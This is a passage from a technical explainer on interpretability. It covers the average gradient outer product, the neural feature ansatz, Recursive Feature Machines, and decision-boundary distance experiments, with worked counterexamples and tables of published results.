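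Now let $f = (x_1^2 - x_2^2)/2$. The gradient is $(x_1, -x_2, 0, \dots, 0)$, and $G$ is exactly the same. Yet

$$\frac{x_1^2 - x_2^2}{2} = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt 2},$$

so this score is the product of two different features, each at 45 degrees to $x_1$ and $x_2$. Every direction in the plane is an eigenvector of $G$ with the same eigenvalue, so the matrix doesn't favour either pair. Even $(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2$, which isn't a product of two linear features at all, has the same $G$. The separate gradients do distinguish these functions. At $(1, 0)$, for example, the gradient is $(0, 1)$ for the first and $(1, 0)$ for the second. The averaging loses that information.

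Unequal eigenvalues don't solve the problem, because eigenvectors of $G$ are perpendicular and features needn't be. They can mislead even when the features are perpendicular. Tansley and colleagues consider a network with two ReLU units that computes $\max(0, x_1) + \max(0, x_2)$, on inputs spread evenly over the four quadrants. The gradient is $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(0,0)$, depending on the quadrant, and

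$$G = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvectors point along $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, but the units detect $x_1$ and $x_2$.

### Do a layer's weights follow the same matrix?

The first layer of a network multiplies the input by a weight matrix $W$. Since $v^{T}W^{T}W v = \|Wv\|^2$, the matrix $W^{T}W$ shows how strongly the layer responds to a change in each direction $v$. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) proposes that training makes $W^{T}W$ proportional to $G$, so that a layer amplifies the directions that most affect the output. The paper calls this the neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess about the form of an answer). For a later layer, $G$ is computed from gradients with respect to that layer's inputs. *Science* published a version of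 the paper in 2024.

The table shows how well the entries of the two matrices correlated in trained networks.

| Networks | Data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, first layer | Four tasks on photographs of faces | 0.970 to 0.998 |
| Fully connected, five hidden layers | 121 tabular datasets | Median above 0.85 |
| AlexNet, VGG and ResNet | ImageNet | Mostly above 0.9 |

The ImageNet results come from Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*. They took gradients with respect to small image patches, because a convolutional filter processes one patch at a time. In early layers, both matrices emphasised edges. According to Tansley and colleagues, experiments on recurrent networks and transformers also support the ansatz.

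Some of this correlation is there by construction. If $g$ is the rest of the network after the first multiplication, then $\nabla f = W^{T}\nabla g$, and

$$G = W^{T} K W,$$

where $K$ is the average outer product of the gradients of $g$. The matrix $G$ therefore depends on $W$ whether or not the network has learned anything. In one of Tansley and colleagues' networks with five linear layers, the similarity between $W^{T}W$ and a suitable power of $G$ was already 0.915 before training, and training raised it to 1.000. Beaglehole and colleagues also checked untrained networks and found lower correlations than after training, so training does add something.

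The correlation can also be high when one matrix is missing a feature. The matrices $\begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$ and $\begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$ have a correlation of 0.995, although the second is zero along one of the two directions.

Even exact proportionality wouldn't identify the network's units. Rotating a layer's outputs, as Bau and colleagues did, changes what its units respond to. But a rotation $Q$ that turns the weights $W$ into $QW$ leaves $W^{T}W$ unchanged, because $(QW)^{T}(QW) = W^{T}W$. So $W^{T}W$ shows which directions a layer amplifies, but not how the layer divides them among its units.

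### Finding an unexpected cue

The diagonal of $G$ can still help identify which parts of an image a network relies on. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to tell whether people in photographs were wearing lipstick, and it reached 90.79 percent accuracy. The largest diagonal entries were around the eyes. Accuracy fell by only 3.66 percentage points when they replaced everyone's lips with those of one person, but by 27.22 points when they replaced the area around the eyes where the entries were largest.

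The two replaced areas may have differed in size, so the comparison isn't exact, but the network clearly relied on the eyes. This result is more encouraging than that of Adebayo and colleagues, who found that explanations rarely revealed an unknown cue. The photographs suited the method because the eyes are in nearly the same place in each one. In BlockMNIST, where the digit can be in either block, the diagonal of $G$ would mark both blocks and wouldn't show which one mattered for a particular image.

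For other tasks on the same photographs, the team trained new networks on only the 2 percent of pixel values with the largest diagonal entries of $W^{T}W$, and accuracy consistently rose. The mask was the same for every photograph, so the positions of the removed pixels couldn't reveal the class, unlike in remove-and-retrain.

### The same matrix in a model without neurons

One can compute $G$ for any differentiable model, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues used this to make a kernel machine learn features. A kernel machine has no hidden units. It makes a prediction by comparing an input with every training example and adding up the similarities, each with its own weight. They measured similarity by

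$$K_M(x, z) = \exp\big(-\gamma\,\sqrt{(x-z)^{T}M(x-z)}\big),$$

where $M$ determines how much a difference in each direction counts and $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With two inputs and $M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$, for instance, two examples that differ only in the second input count as identical.

The algorithm, called the Recursive Feature Machine, first sets $M$ to the identity matrix and fits the kernel machine. It then computes $G$ for the fitted model, uses $G$ as the new $M$, and repeats. On 121 tabular datasets, its average accuracy was 85.37 percent, compared with 83.76 percent for the same kernel with a fixed $M$ and 79.37 percent for neural networks. This is good evidence that $G$ contains information useful for prediction.

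On 12 tasks with photographs of faces, the leading eigenvectors of the learned $M$ and of a neural network's $W^{T}W$ had a correlation above 0.99. This agreement suggests that both models found real structure in the data. It also limits what we can learn about a network from the matrix, since a model with no units produced nearly the same leading direction.

Two models can also solve the same task with different feature matrices. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) shows that Recursive Feature Machines can learn modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 61. In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of the algorithm on the same half of all such sums. Both answered the other half perfectly but learned different feature matrices. So a kernel machine's features aren't a reliable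 substitute for those of a network trained on the same data.

Some extensions apply the idea inside a model. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) describes a deep version that alternates between multiplying by $G$ and applying random, untrained units. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) uses Recursive Feature Machines as probes and takes the eigenvectors of $G$ as concept vectors. The paper reports that this method is especially useful when a concept needs more than one direction or depends on a direction nonlinearly. Such a vector may still mix concepts, for the reason illustrated by the sum of two ReLUs.

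### Proofs and counterexamples

Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove their ansatz in several special cases. Their most general theorem covers deep ReLU networks with normally distributed inputs and very wide, random later layers. But the theorem holds for any first-layer weights, including untrained ones, so it can't explain how training produces good features. Beaglehole et al. (2024), in *Feature Learning as Alignment*, study training and prove that a related alignment arises with high probability in specific high-dimensional settings.

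Tansley and colleagues give a fuller account of networks without nonlinear units. Let $f(x) = W_2W_1x$, and suppose the layers are balanced, meaning that $W_2^{T}W_2 = W_1W_1^{T}$. If this is true at the start, training by very small gradient steps preserves it. Then

$$G = W_1^{T}W_2^{T}W_2W_1 = W_1^{T}W_1W_1^{T}W_1 = (W_1^{T}W_1)^2,$$

so $W_1^{T}W_1$ is the square root of $G$. With $L$ layers, it is $G^{1/L}$. If the layers don't start out balanced, weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, brings them towards balance. The eigenvectors are the same for every depth, but the layer's preference between them isn't. If the eigenvalues of $G$ are 100 and 1, those of $W_1^{T}W_1$ are 10 and 1 with two layers, and about 2.5 and 1 with five.

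The ansatz fails for the sum of two ReLUs, because $W^{T}W$ is the identity and no power of $G$ is proportional to it. Tansley and colleagues then add a third unit with input weights $(1, 1)$ and an output weight of zero. $W^{T}W$ becomes $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}$, which is proportional to $G$. A network can therefore satisfy the ansatz because of a unit that has no effect on its output.

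Another of their examples shows that $G$ can exaggerate small ripples. Let

$$f = \tfrac{1}{10}\cos(100\,x_1) + x_2,$$

with $x_1$ spread evenly between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. The first term is never larger than 0.1 in absolute value, but its mean squared derivative is 50, compared with 1 for the second term. The leading eigenvector of $G$ therefore points along $x_1$, although $x_2$ alone predicts the output almost perfectly.

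Boix-Adsera and colleagues replace the ansatz with an equation that must hold once training with weight decay has converged. If $h_i$ is the activation that enters the layer for training input $i$, $\ell_i$ is the loss on that input and $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay, then

$$W^{T}W = -\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\nabla_h \ell_i)\, h_i^{T}.$$

The proof sets the derivative of the full training objective with respect to $W$ to zero and multiplies by $W^{T}$. The resulting formula for $W^{T}W$ multiplies each gradient by the activation instead of by itself, as $G$ does. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, the formula generally matched $W^{T}W$ better than $G$ did. In some constructed cases, $G$ was nearly uncorrelated with $W^{T}W$. In the kernel algorithm, however, the choice made little difference. Average accuracy on 120 datasets was 85.22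 percent with the formula and 85.10 percent with $G$.

### Distance to the boundary in chosen directions

Like every gradient method, $G$ measures slopes at the inputs, which may be some distance from the boundary. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) therefore measures how far an input must move in chosen directions before the predicted class changes. It uses DeepFool with each step restricted to those directions.

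For a linear classifier with margin $m$, this distance is

$$\frac{|m(x)|}{\|P\,\nabla m\|},$$

where $P$ projects the gradient onto the permitted directions. A short distance then means the same as a large gradient in those directions. In a deep network, the distance also reflects how the gradient changes on the way to the boundary.

They began with 10,000 artificial training examples, each with 100 coordinates. The two classes differed along one known direction, and the 99 directions perpendicular to it contained only independent noise. The paper's formula puts the classes 10 units apart, but the measured distances suggest 5. They trained a network with ten hidden layers and, for comparison, a logistic regression, which is linear. The table gives the median distance to the boundary for 1,000 examples.

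| Permitted directions | Deep network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| The informative direction | 2.50 | 2.49 |
| All 99 perpendicular directions | 12.36 | 38.3 |
| Three random directions among those 99 | 102.0 | 193.0 |
| Three random directions among all 100 | 27.9 | 12.1 |

The boundary was much closer along the informative direction than along the perpendicular ones, even when the search could combine all 99 of them. But neither model ignored the noise completely, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues go slightly too far in claiming that networks create boundaries only along directions that help distinguish the classes. With a finite training set, even a linear classifier gives the noise some weight.

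The last row shows why the choice of directions matters. Three random directions usually overlap slightly with the informative one, so the distance is moderate and doesn't reveal which direction is informative.

### Changing the data to move the boundary

The informative directions in photographs are unknown, so the experiments used the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies correspond to broad shapes and high frequencies to fine detail. For MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was much closer in low-frequency directions than in high-frequency ones. For CIFAR-10, the distances were more even across frequencies.

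The networks' architecture, rather than the data, could have caused this. To test this, the team swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. For MNIST and ImageNet, the short distances moved to the high frequencies, although the new profile wasn't an exact mirror image of the old one. The architecture was the same, so the data must have caused most of the difference.

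In another experiment, they removed the high frequencies from CIFAR-10, leaving a quarter of the frequency components. A network trained on these images had a much more distant boundary in high-frequency directions. The next table shows the accuracy of networks with the same architecture, DenseNet-121.

| Training images | Tested on original images | Tested on images without fine detail |
|---|---|---|
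| Original | 93.0% | 27.5% |
| Without fine detail | 89.7% | 88.5% |

Removing the fine detail badly disrupted the first network, while adding it back hardly affected the second. The distances had correctly indicated which network was sensitive to fine detail. Training an existing network on the filtered images for a few more epochs also moved its boundary away.

The supplement describes a more elaborate version of this test. The team trained a network on a mixture of images with only low frequencies and images with only high frequencies. The network classified 57 percent of the high-frequency test images correctly. After further training on low-frequency images alone, its accuracy on high-frequency images fell to 10 percent, which is chance level, and the boundary moved far from the images in the high-frequency directions. Training on the mixture again restored the accuracy and brought the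 boundary close again. Together, these interventions are strong evidence that the features available in the training data determine the directions in which the boundary is close.

Data can contain useful information in a direction even when the decision boundary is far away in that direction. Networks trained on ordinary MNIST images were largely insensitive to high frequencies, which they didn't need to classify the digits. But a ResNet-18 trained on images with the low frequencies removed still classified 98.7 percent of similarly filtered test images correctly.

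In the last artificial dataset, either of two directions was enough to separate the classes. The classes had a small gap between them along the first direction and alternated in widely spaced bands along the second. When the gap was very small, the network used the bands and almost ignored the first direction. When the gap was slightly larger, the network abruptly switched to using only the first direction. The distances showed which feature it had learned, but accuracy did not, because it was 100 percent on test data in every case.

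Even so, the distances show only which directions a network uses. In the banded data, a short distance along the second direction doesn't show that the network has learned an alternating pattern, just as $G$ recovers $u$ but not $g$. For photographs, the method is even coarser because wheels, windows and background all contain low frequencies.

A poor choice of directions can also make an uninformative coordinate look important. For the classifier $x_1 - x_2$ with the suppressor $x_2$, the informative direction is $(1, -1)$. The boundary is equally close along $x_1$ and $x_2$ because both coordinates overlap equally with that direction. $G$ also gives the two coordinates equal diagonal entries, no matter how many inputs the average includes. The noise in Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' artificial data was independent across directions, so their experiment contained no suppressors.
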